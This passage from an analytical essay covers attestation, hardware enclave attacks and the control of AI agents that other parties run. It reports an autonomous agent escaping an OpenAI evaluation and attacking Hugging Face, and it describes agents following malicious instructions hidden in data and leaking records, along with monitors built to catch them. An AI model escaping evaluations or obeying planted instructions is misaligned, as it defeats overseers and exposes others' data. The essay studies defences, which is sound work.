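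Finding voices38 has proved harder. The court let Denuvo demand records from three companies whose services the person had used. Van der Sar describes the results in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had no name, e-mail address or internet address on file, and Reddit refused to hand anything over. Valve, which runs Steam, supplied records for seven accounts with different billing names and with connections to countries including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. In November, a few days after voices38 had released a crack for another new game, *Phantom Blade Zero*, Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days.

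## Remote attestation: proving what runs on someone else's machine, 2003 to 2026

Denuvo's checks failed in 2025 because a hypervisor could supply the answers that Denuvo expected. Remote attestation instead uses hardware to give a distant party a signed statement of which code a machine has loaded. Stefik's trusted systems could prove only that they held a certain key. With remote attestation, the hospital could check whether the insurer's computer is running the approved viewing program or an altered copy, and send the patient's record only to the approved one.

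### From startup to the release of a secret

The first widely available version uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that follows a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body founded in 2003. If the insurer's computer has one, the exchange goes as follows:

1. When the computer starts, a small piece of built-in code runs first. It calculates a digest of the next program, records the digest in the TPM and only then starts that program. Each program does the same for the next one, up to the operating system and the viewing program.
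2. The viewing program asks for the record, and the hospital's server replies with a new random number.
3. The TPM signs the random number and the recorded measurements with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The hospital checks the signature, and uses a certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent, so that the insurer cannot reuse an old report. Then it compares the measurements with the values for software it has approved.
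5. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the record so that only the approved software can open it. For example, that software can create a new pair of keys and have the TPM include the public key in the signed report.

Software cannot simply write an approved value into the TPM. It can only add to what is already there, by the rule

new value = H(old value, digest of the next program)

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. An altered viewing program cannot hide, because the computer has recorded its digest before it starts. To get back to the approved value, it would have to find further digests that happen to lead there, which would take far too long. Restarting the computer clears the register, but it also starts the measurements again from the beginning.

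The report shows that a machine with a genuine key loaded certain code, but not that the code behaves well. If the approved viewing program has a flaw, the insurer's administrator may be able to take control of it after it loads without changing the measurements. The report also does not show that the program's inputs are true. A correct program will open the record for anyone who types a named clerk's password, and will keep it past the thirtieth day if the administrator can set back the clock it uses.

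### Usage control on measured machines

Park and Sandhu's usage control model had assumed a monitor on the client's computer, and attestation offered a way to provide one. In 2005 Sandhu and Xinwen Zhang proposed an architecture for people who share files directly. Each computer has a "trusted reference monitor" that relies on the computer's security hardware. The monitor checks the programs on that computer and enforces the rules set by each file's owner. Before one computer sends a file to another, it can use attestation to check the other's monitor.

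Three years later, Zhang, Seifert and Sandhu described a working prototype in *Security Enforcement Model for Distributed Usage Control*. In their example, a hospital sends a patient's data to a desktop computer in a clinic. The hospital first follows the steps above and checks the startup software, the monitor and the programs that supply information to the monitor. It then sends the data with a policy, which the clinic's computer translates into rules for SELinux, a set of mandatory access controls in the Linux operating system.

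One of these rules lets a medical program open a file only if the program is unaltered and the computer is in an approved place. Otherwise the program can see that the file exists but cannot open it. SELinux checks the rule at every read or write, so a nurse who carries a laptop out of the clinic loses access at the next read. This is the "continuity" that Park and Sandhu had asked for, except that SELinux could not withdraw access to a file that a program had already mapped into its memory.

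The integrity check added little delay. An access took 95 microseconds with it and 88 without. But Zhang and colleagues measured only the prototype's speed, not whether a computer's owner could defeat it. The location rule is one weak point, because the computer works out where it is from its network address or the nearest Wi-Fi access point. The hospital can verify the program that reports the location, but whoever runs the clinic's network can give that program false information.

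The list of approved values is also hard to maintain. Every update to a program changes its digest, so the hospital would have to keep approving new versions of everything it measures. Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz had proposed a remedy, semantic remote attestation, in 2004. The hospital would use a digest to check only a virtual machine, the layer of software that runs programs written in languages such as Java. The virtual machine would then examine the viewing program and report what that program can do.

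Under this scheme, the hospital could accept any version of the program that cannot open a network connection. This property is closer to what the hospital wants to know than a digest is. But the hospital has to trust the virtual machine to check it, and the virtual machine is itself a large and complicated program. Some properties are also much harder to check than others. A virtual machine can block network connections fairly easily, but it cannot determine from the code whether the program uses the record only to settle this claim.

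### The dispute over Trusted Computing

By then many people objected to the whole idea. In 2002 Microsoft had announced a design called Palladium, in which protected programs would run beyond the reach of ordinary Windows and attest themselves to outsiders. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge (not the Anderson who described the reference monitor), published a widely read FAQ about Palladium and similar plans.

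Anderson objected mainly that these designs moved control of a computer from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. A word processor could encrypt its documents so that no rival program could open them, which would make it expensive for customers to switch. A company or a government could use the same mechanism to block documents on other people's computers.

The defenders replied that owners could leave the features off and still run any software they liked. Anderson thought this choice would mean little once important services refused computers that had them off. David Safford of IBM argued instead that the TPM protected the owner's keys from malicious software and was poorly suited to DRM. He said that film companies could not keep track of the approved values for so many combinations of hardware and software, and that the chip was not meant to resist an owner who attacked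 the hardware. This was a good answer to Anderson, but the chip's weakness against physical attack also meant that the hospital could not rely on it against a determined insurer.

In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested a compromise called "owner override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer make it report false measurements. Owners could still use attestation to find out whether somebody else had tampered with their machines, but nobody could use it against them. This would answer most of Anderson's objections but make attestation useless to the hospital. No design could have satisfied both sides, because they wanted incompatible things.

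Microsoft never released Palladium as planned. TPMs became standard in personal computers, but mainly for purposes that their owners support. For example, Windows uses the chip to protect the key to an encrypted disk in case somebody steals the laptop.

The argument resumed in 2023, when Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the visitor's browser for a signed verdict on the device and its software, issued by a third party such as the maker of the operating system. The engineers wanted to help websites detect automated visitors and faked views of advertisements. Critics, including the makers of the rival browsers Firefox and Brave, feared that websites would shut out unusual browsers and operating systems. The engineers had considered having browsers withhold the verdict on a small share of visits, so that no site could require one. Like Schoen's override,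 this would have protected users by making the scheme unsuitable for enforcement. Google dropped the proposal that November.

### The Blu-ray player that relied on SGX

Meanwhile, Intel had reduced the amount of software a distant party has to approve. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment introduced in 2015, let a program place some of its code and data in an "enclave" that even the operating system cannot read. The attestation report identifies the code in the enclave, so a hospital would have to approve only the part of the viewing program that handles the record.

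CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on personal computers, relied on SGX, as the AACS rules required. The player came without keys for the discs, and CyberLink's server sent them after SGX had attested that the request was from the genuine player.

In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues tested how well this worked. They extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor that lacked the fix for a known flaw, which let them sign reports about enclaves that did not exist. CyberLink's server accepted such a report and sent them the disc keys, which they used to play an unmodified disc in another program on a Linux computer without SGX.

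CyberLink could have prevented this attack by rejecting machines that lacked security updates, which an SGX report identifies, but it chose to accept them. Customers had to install these updates in the computer's startup software, which few people know how to do. Manufacturers also took about 52 days after a flaw became public to release updates for half of their products. CyberLink therefore had to choose between shutting out paying customers and trusting machines with known flaws, as streaming services do when they support old phones.

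Even a customer who accepts only perfect reports may get one from a vulnerable machine. The same researchers studied Secret Network, a blockchain that hides the details of its users' transactions. It kept the same master key in the enclave of every participating computer, and anyone whose computer passed attestation could join. A flaw in some Intel processors became public on 9 August 2022, but in October Intel's attestation service was still reporting affected machines as trusted. The researchers bought one, joined the network and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

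According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a website about the study, Intel had planned to stop trusting unpatched machines in March 2023 but moved the date up to November 2022 for some of them. Secret Network stopped admitting new computers within days and later replaced the key, but it could not make past transactions private again. Similarly, a hospital that learned of a flaw after releasing a record could not make that record private again.

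Intel left SGX out of its 11th and 12th generations of consumer processors, so people who bought Ultra HD Blu-ray discs can't legitimately play them on computers with those chips. According to *Full AACSess*, a CCC talk at a German hackers' conference, legitimate playback on a computer requires PowerDVD, Windows 10 and an Intel processor from the 7th to the 10th generation. The campaign Day Against DRM objects to SGX for the reason Anderson gave, comparing an enclave to a room in your own house that you may not enter.

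### The memory attacks of 2025

Trusted execution environments survived in servers. Current ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. Cloud companies rent these protected machines to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. The processor encrypts what it stores in the memory chips because they sit outside it on the motherboard.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that put a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module:

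| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

An earlier estimate was that such equipment would cost about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *Poster*) used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron for TEE.fail. They also needed control of the server's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at a company that uses this hardware, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap.

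All three attacks exploit the fact that the processor encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated Intel server and extracted the key used to authenticate its attestation reports. They could then sign a report about any software, and it would pass at Intel's highest level of trust.

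A stolen key is more useful to a cheat than a stolen record. The insurer could use it to attest an ordinary computer with no protection, and the hospital would send every future record there. The researchers ran a program that gives users access to a language model without any protection, and it still passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors because they used an Nvidia report from a different computer. This is a warning for plans to attest AI agents in hardware, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) includes among its proposals.

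One target was BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions. Flashbots, the organisation behind it, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory, and that the real system restricts operators to prevent such attacks. This is a fair defence of BuilderNet, but it relies on those restrictions rather than on the processor.

The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, so servers that use them will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in service.

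### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD set that limit because they designed these features for data centres, where the customer worries about the cloud company's software and its remote administrators. Guards and locked doors there keep other people away from the motherboards.

Resisting physical attacks also reduces performance. The consumer version of SGX encrypted data differently each time it wrote to memory and detected attempts to restore old data, but it could protect only about 512 megabytes. Intel dropped both safeguards from the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte. The server version outlasted the consumer one, so the remaining version of SGX lacks this protection against hostile owners.

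Despite this exclusion, AMD released updates in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls them additional protection against an attack outside its threat model. AMD probably made the exception because an update could fix this flaw, whereas stopping the memory attacks would require new processors.

The exclusion leaves customers of large cloud companies with a limited risk. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where Battering RAM was developed, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes of attack and warns that the attack leaves no trace. But an outsider would have to get past the guards, and a cloud company caught attacking its own customers would lose a lot of business.

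If an insurer keeps the server in its own building, its administrator already has physical access to the machine, controls the operating system and can take weeks over an attack. The equipment costs less than $1,000 and works on every record, while in the earlier audit example the insurer gained $10,000 by keeping just one. The vendors' security promises exclude attacks that use physical access. An operator has that access by definition, so a policy setter who distrusts the operator has no promise from the vendors that covers such attacks.

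Many blockchain projects made this mistake. Chuang and colleagues found that they used trusted execution environments so that nobody would have to trust the operators, yet let anyone join with a computer kept anywhere. According to the developer's forum post, having several operators run the same calculation helps catch wrong answers, because one honest operator is enough to reveal them, but it doesn't protect a secret that all the operators hold, because any dishonest one can leak it.

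Suppose there are five operators, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking its hardware. A wrong answer can pass unnoticed only if all five do so, which has a probability of 0.05^5, or about one in three million. The probability that at least one exposes the secret is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. Adding operators reduces the risk of an unnoticed wrong answer but increases the risk of exposure, and the hospital is mostly concerned about exposure.

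### Attacks without touching the machine

Some attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks does not cover them. AMD's attestation reports identify the version of the processor's internal software, which lets a customer refuse machines with known flaws. The processor derives each version's signing key by repeatedly hashing a root secret, with more rounds for older versions. Old software therefore cannot calculate a newer version's key and use it to sign reports that identify it as the newer version.

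Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Anyone who has this secret can forge a valid report for any version. A hospital that required the latest update could therefore receive a valid report from a machine that did not have it.

Another attack, Fabricked, could let a malicious cloud company read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports, although AMD had promised protection against this kind of attacker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the attack works through startup software that cloud companies control and that AMD's threat model treats as untrusted.

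### Certifying who has the machine

The memory attacks gave customers a new reason to ask where a machine is, which an ordinary attestation report does not show. According to the developer's forum post, Google publishes the startup software for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on a suitable computer in a basement and produce a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

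Intel's answer is a signed statement of ownership. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a format in which a named owner, such as a cloud company, vouches for a particular Intel machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a similar scheme for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation vouching for the machine reads each processor's unique number from evidence signed by the manufacturer and issues its own certificate for that number. A customer checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the report and the certificate carry the same number. In Sakurai's tests on Intel servers, the second check added about five milliseconds.

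The certificate's value depends on which organisation it names. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach that organisation's machines and leaves the organisation responsible for keeping them out. If the insurer certifies its own server, the hospital learns only that the party it distrusts holds the server.

The hospital could instead require the insurer to process records on a machine rented from a cloud company. The hardware would restrict the insurer's software, and the cloud company would keep the insurer's staff away from the hardware. Both sides would have to trust the cloud company, as with the third party that Kent considered in 1980. The insurer's clerks would still read the records on their own screens, outside the protected machine.

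## AI agents run by others: where the rules sit, 2025 to 2026

If the insurer has an AI agent handle its claims, the hospital may be dealing with several operators and machines instead of one of each. Several companies usually supply and control the parts of an agent, so a rule about the patient's record can sit in several places. How well the rule binds the insurer depends on who can change it in the place where it sits.

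### Four parts with different owners

An agent has four parts:

- The *model* reads text and proposes the next step.
- The *runtime* is the program around the model, which carries out the steps that the model proposes.
- The *tools* are the services that the runtime calls, such as a payment system or the hospital's records server.
- The *data* is everything the agent reads or produces, including the patient's record.

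Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe the many parties that can be involved when an agent runs on rented computers. A cloud company supplies the machines and a model provider the model. Another company may write the agent's instructions or adapt the model to a particular job, others run the tools, and the user supplies confidential data. In their example, one agent summarises sensitive employee data for a company's compliance department while another fetches supporting documents. Both agents depend on a model hosted elsewhere and on outside services, such as one that scores fraud risk.

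Who controls the model matters most to the hospital. If the insurer rents a hosted model, the insurer's runtime sends each request to the vendor's servers. The insurer can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its numerical parameters, and run it on its own computers.

| Part | Who controls it with a hosted model | Who controls it with an open-weight model run by the insurer |
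|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor | The insurer |
| Runtime | The insurer | The insurer |
| Hospital's records server (a tool) | The hospital | The hospital |
| Released copies of the record | The insurer and the vendor | The insurer |

The company that hosts a model can watch what the agent reads and refuse to serve it, but it also receives the record. An open-weight model can keep the record inside the insurer's building, which fits the rule against forwarding, but then no outsider sees what the agent does with the record. The insurer could also rent an open-weight model that another company runs on its own servers. Chocron and colleagues treat this like any other hosted model, because every request still reaches an outside company and is tied to an account there.

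### Who can change each rule

A rule about the agent's conduct can sit in five places:

| Where the rule sits | Who can change it with a hosted model | Who can change it with an open-weight model run by the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The vendor | The insurer, by training the model further |
| Checks on the model provider's servers | The vendor | There are no such servers |
| Permission settings in the runtime | The insurer | The insurer |
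| The tool server | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |
| Contract terms | The parties to the contract | The parties to the contract |

Vendors train models to refuse some requests, but the results are uneven. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports tests in which some models carried out attacks that others refused. When a stranger without credentials made a harmful request and no other safeguard was in place, the models refused only 20 per cent of the time. Training is also poorly suited to the hospital's own rules, because a vendor trains one model for all its customers and has no reason to teach it that this record expires after 30 days.

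A vendor can also check requests as they arrive and suspend an account that breaks its rules. But it sees only what the runtime sends, so it would not notice if the runtime saved a copy of the record to disk.

The runtime's permission settings can be much more specific. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research designs that let users set their own permissions, and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Twelve of the research designs enforce permissions with ordinary program code or by asking the user, rather than leaving the decision to another AI model. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval so often that it became a burden or to use an AI reviewer that gave users little information about its decisions. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for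 that browser.

These settings protect the person who uses the agent. Most of the research designs that specify an adversary guard against the agent itself, which may make mistakes or follow malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Several guard against outside tools, and one guards against the agent's provider. None treats the user as an adversary. The commercial agents also let users change their permissions later, which is sensible if the permissions are meant to protect the user. But if the hospital persuaded the insurer to enter a ban on forwarding, somebody at the insurer could later remove it.

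The hospital has the most control at its own records server, where a reference monitor checks each request the same way whichever model or runtime the insurer uses.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves to others

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A client in the agent's runtime requests a list of tools from a tool server, which returns the list with a description of each tool. The model uses these descriptions to choose a tool.

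The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, in its November version, sets out several security principles. For example, a tool server may ask to use the agent's model for its own task, but the user must explicitly approve this and should control which results the server can see. According to the specification, however, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It recommends that developers "should" build consent and access controls into their own applications. In technical standards, "should" means that a developer may depart from the recommendation for a good reason.

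The 2025 versions of the specification also advise developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool "read-only", but the client cannot inspect the tool's code, which runs on the server. Conversely, the hospital could write "delete this record after 30 days" in its tool's description, and the insurer's model would read it, but nothing in the protocol would make the insurer's runtime delete the record.

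A new version of MCP followed on 28 July 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, it moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, who have 12 months to prepare. It is also "stateless", so a server no longer has to keep a session with each client. Meiri, a researcher at the security company Akamai, was among those who examined the consequences. The client now holds the information about a task in progress, and the server has to check what the client sends back. If the hospital stored its count of five views in that information, the insurer would hold the count.

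Other changes help whoever runs a tool server. The security company Adversa AI lists stricter checks on which login service issued a client's credentials, and a way for a gateway in front of the server to enforce rules on incoming requests. These improve the decision about whether to release the record, but they do not govern what the insurer's runtime does with it afterwards. In May 2026, two months before the new version, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had outlined gaps to address before using MCP safely in security-critical settings.

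### Runtimes that prove what they are

Before releasing a record, the hospital could ask the insurer to prove which runtime it is using. Remote attestation was meant for this, and several research groups have adapted it to agents despite the attacks on the underlying hardware.

Bodea and colleagues built a system called Omega, which runs agents inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor. It also uses an Nvidia graphics processor that keeps the model's memory hidden from the cloud company. Omega works as follows:

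1. A small monitor starts first and has the highest privileges. The software that enforces the rules runs one level below it. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, where they cannot alter the software that supervises them.
2. Omega measures the agent's code, its model and the other components that influence its behaviour. It combines the digests into a single identity that an outsider can check.
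3. When the agent tries to call a tool or contact another agent, the supervising software compares the request with a written policy and blocks it if the policy does not allow it.
4. Omega records each action in a log that reveals later tampering.

In a benchmark of attacks on MCP, Omega's policies prevented a range of them without stopping the agents from working. The system was about as fast as an unprotected one. It is also more practical than giving every agent its own protected virtual machine, because each machine took about 18 seconds to start and one server can hold only about 500.

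Omega treats the cloud company's software as hostile. Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and that a component behaves as expected once Omega has measured it. They exclude physical attacks, so Omega's guarantees to the hospital would be much weaker on a machine in the insurer's own building than on one rented from a cloud company. In either case, the agent's user supplies the policy, so the hospital would have to refuse to release the record without evidence that Omega was applying a policy the hospital had approved.

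Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), from November 2026, addresses agents that work across organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents. Before an agent acts on a request, ATI checks the certificate and compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved list. It then checks each tool call against further rules.

The researchers simulated eight organisations and staged 14 kinds of attack between two of them, using five different models. With all the checks on, the share of attacks that ATI contained rose from 43 to 84 per cent, and the checks added only about 174 microseconds to each request. The comparison with the approved list did especially well:

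| What the attacker changed | Attacks stopped before the relevant check | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| The code of one of its tools | 81% | 100% |
| The agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |

The simulation, however, ran inside one process, and ATI compared values without a signed report. Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would have added nothing because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. With the hospital and the insurer, there would be such a party. The results show that ATI catches an altered agent when it receives accurate information about that agent, but the simulation did not test whether a dishonest organisation could supply false information.

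Nguyen and Husain also describe a version for real use, in which every request carries a signed report of what the agent is running. The receiving organisation compares the report with a record of the approved setup, which the agent's own organisation has certified. The hospital could use this to detect an outsider who had tampered with the insurer's agent. But the insurer would certify its own agent, and the simulation did not measure the computer running the agent.

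Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, use "attestation" to mean checking what an agent does rather than what code it has loaded. They designed their system, AEGIS, for the large shared computers that scientists use. They were worried about an agent that has a legitimate user's permissions but follows malicious instructions hidden in a data file. Such an agent can pass every identity check and send confidential data out through its normal connection to a hosted model.

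AEGIS gives each agent a profile that lists the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor on each computer records the agent's actions and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent violates its profile, AEGIS can slow it down, withdraw its access to files, or suspend or end its job.

AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers implemented, typically in less than a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tested. The profiles alone caught 75 per cent of attacks, and adding a check for known attack patterns raised this to 100 per cent. Even such a short delay could matter to the hospital, because a patient's record is small enough to be sent outside in that time.

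AEGIS assumes that the defender controls the cluster, including the monitors and the verifier, and that the attacker starts without administrator access. It could therefore help an honest insurer if someone hijacks its agent. The researchers did not test it against a hostile operator, who would have the defender's control over the cluster.

### Showing whom an agent acts for

An agent can also prove whose authority it has without proving what software it runs. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that a person issue a signed credential to an agent. A service that receives the credential can verify that the holder is an AI agent, whom it represents and what that person has allowed it to do.

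The design extends two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password, as when a calendar program reads someone's appointments. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. The new credential would also identify the agent, describe its properties and limits, and restrict it to a particular task or context.

In one example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent submits treatment details and an insurer's agent checks whether the policy covers them. Without credentials on both sides, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims. The insurer might also reject genuine claims because it could not verify them.

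Another of their examples concerns a medical agent that can read text but not watch video. It logs in under a doctor's name, and the portal treats it as able to use everything in the patient's file. The agent misses a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it has not used all the information. If the agent's credential listed its limits, the portal could prompt a person to review the recording.

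The paper offers a design and examples rather than an experiment, but the design would improve the hospital's rule about named staff. A delegation credential could show that a named clerk had authorised this agent to read one patient's record for one claim, and the hospital's server could refuse any other request. The credential would not restrict what the insurer's runtime did with the record after its release.

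Websites can use a simpler version of the same idea to identify agents. A browser normally identifies itself with a short text called the "user-agent string", which the site has to trust. In the proposed Web Bot Auth system, an agent's provider publishes a public key and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides whether to admit the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025.

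The signature stops anyone without the key from using the provider's name. A site can then admit some agents and refuse others, instead of guessing from visitors' behaviour which ones are automated. This method works only for agents whose providers choose to sign, and a provider has little reason to sign if it expects a site to refuse its agent.

### Tracing an agent to an account

When an agent causes harm without identifying itself, the model provider's logs may show who was running it. But the provider does not know which of its many accounts to check, and the victim, who saw what the agent did, cannot access the logs.

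In 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack on its systems by an autonomous agent. OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations, from which the agent had escaped. Nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected, because nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI.

Chocron and colleagues propose a procedure for connecting the evidence:

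1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority places distinctive content where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference number in a reply to the agent's message, and notes the time.
3. The agent's runtime passes the content to the hosted model, so it appears in the vendor's log under the operator's account.
4. The authority sends the vendor the content and a narrow time window.
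5. The vendor searches its logs for that period and finds the account. It can then warn the operator or suspend the account, and can disclose the operator's details if the law requires it.

In the researchers' tests, exact text such as a reference number almost always identified the right session when the operator was not trying to avoid detection. For malicious operators, the researchers used marks that were part of the content's meaning rather than its exact words, and that an agent needs to do its task. They found that these marks still worked when an operator rewrote what the agent received.

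The procedure's main advantage over attestation is that it needs no help from the operator. But it assumes that the vendor keeps logs, links them correctly to accounts and answers requests honestly, and that the authority can put content where the agent will read it. It does not cover an agent that runs entirely on the operator's own computers, because no vendor has a log to search.

The hospital already puts a different reference number in each recipient's copy. If an unknown agent had a patient's record, an authority could use this procedure to look for the account behind the agent. However, the vendor can search only the logs it has kept, and these may still contain parts of the record after the hospital's 30-day limit. A strict deletion rule that covered the vendor would also remove the evidence needed to trace the agent.

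### Amazon and Perplexity

The most prominent legal dispute over these questions concerns online shopping. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the customer's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return the next step for the customer's computer to carry out.

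Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed when an agent was active and let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge considered it a close call but sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the store. An appeals court suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

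On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the court had to decide who was using it to access Amazon's computers. The customer's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

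Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts with considerable independence and takes its directions from Perplexity, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Smith replied that receiving pictures and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers. He added that the law is mainly criminal, and courts interpret criminal laws narrowly when their meaning is unclear. On Amazon's interpretation, customers might have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity.

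Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing for retailers about the case, called the decision "an early and influential guidepost". Smith described it much more modestly. The court did not decide whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gained access, or whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It also said that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

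Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). These rulings concerned only the temporary order, so the lawsuit continued in the lower court.

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers'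 log-in details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

Amazon's block runs on its own servers, so it needs no cooperation from Meta's software, but Amazon must recognise the agent. Amazon's conditions of use also cover agents it fails to recognise, but they bind the customer, and a shop has little to gain from suing its customers. The hospital can rely more on a contract because it deals with a single, known insurer.

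### Who should decide

Researchers disagree about how much power a service should have to refuse agents. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms have too much. They think anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent instead. In their view, agents should identify themselves and the people they represent. Platforms should be open about how they treat agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means available.

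*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three ways of deciding which AI agents may use a platform. If platforms decide, customers and agent companies invest too little in useful agents, because a platform can shut the agents out after the money is spent. If customers decide, agent companies invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the cost of a security failure or privacy breach. Under the third arrangement, a platform must admit agents that meet certified standards for security, privacy and accountability, and may refuse the rest.

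Zhang and Xu's simulations favour certification, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate effects in a real market. The model also gives reasons to leave control with the platform where the risks to third parties are large, which fits the hospital better than Amazon. A shopper who sends an agent to Amazon mostly risks their own money and data, whereas the insurer's agent would be reading about a patient who had not sent it.

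### Model providers and unofficial clients

Model providers have had a similar dispute with their own customers, but over the runtime. Early in 2026 Anthropic began stopping customers from running other companies' coding agents on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, which it intended for its own programs. Customers could still use outside agents with Claude if they paid by usage.

The dispute was largely about money. A flat rate is profitable only if most customers use much less than the maximum, and an agent that works all day can use far more than a person typing questions. Customers objected that they had paid for access to the model and should be free to choose which program they used it with. Those programs competed with Anthropic's own coding agent, so the restriction also affected competition.

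Here Anthropic sets the policy and the customer is the operator. Anthropic does not control the customer's computer, but the runtime is of little use without the model, which runs only on servers that Anthropic controls. Anthropic can therefore refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over an insurer that has already downloaded it.

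## Which rules can bind an agent that someone else runs

A hospital has the same kind of power over its records that Anthropic has over its model, as long as the records stay on the hospital's server. Suppose the insurer now handles claims with an AI agent. The agent logs in to the hospital's server, reads what it needs, decides whether the policy covers the treatment and pays the hospital. The insurer operates the runtime and a vendor hosts the model. The hospital wants seven rules to apply:

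- The agent makes at most 200 queries a day.
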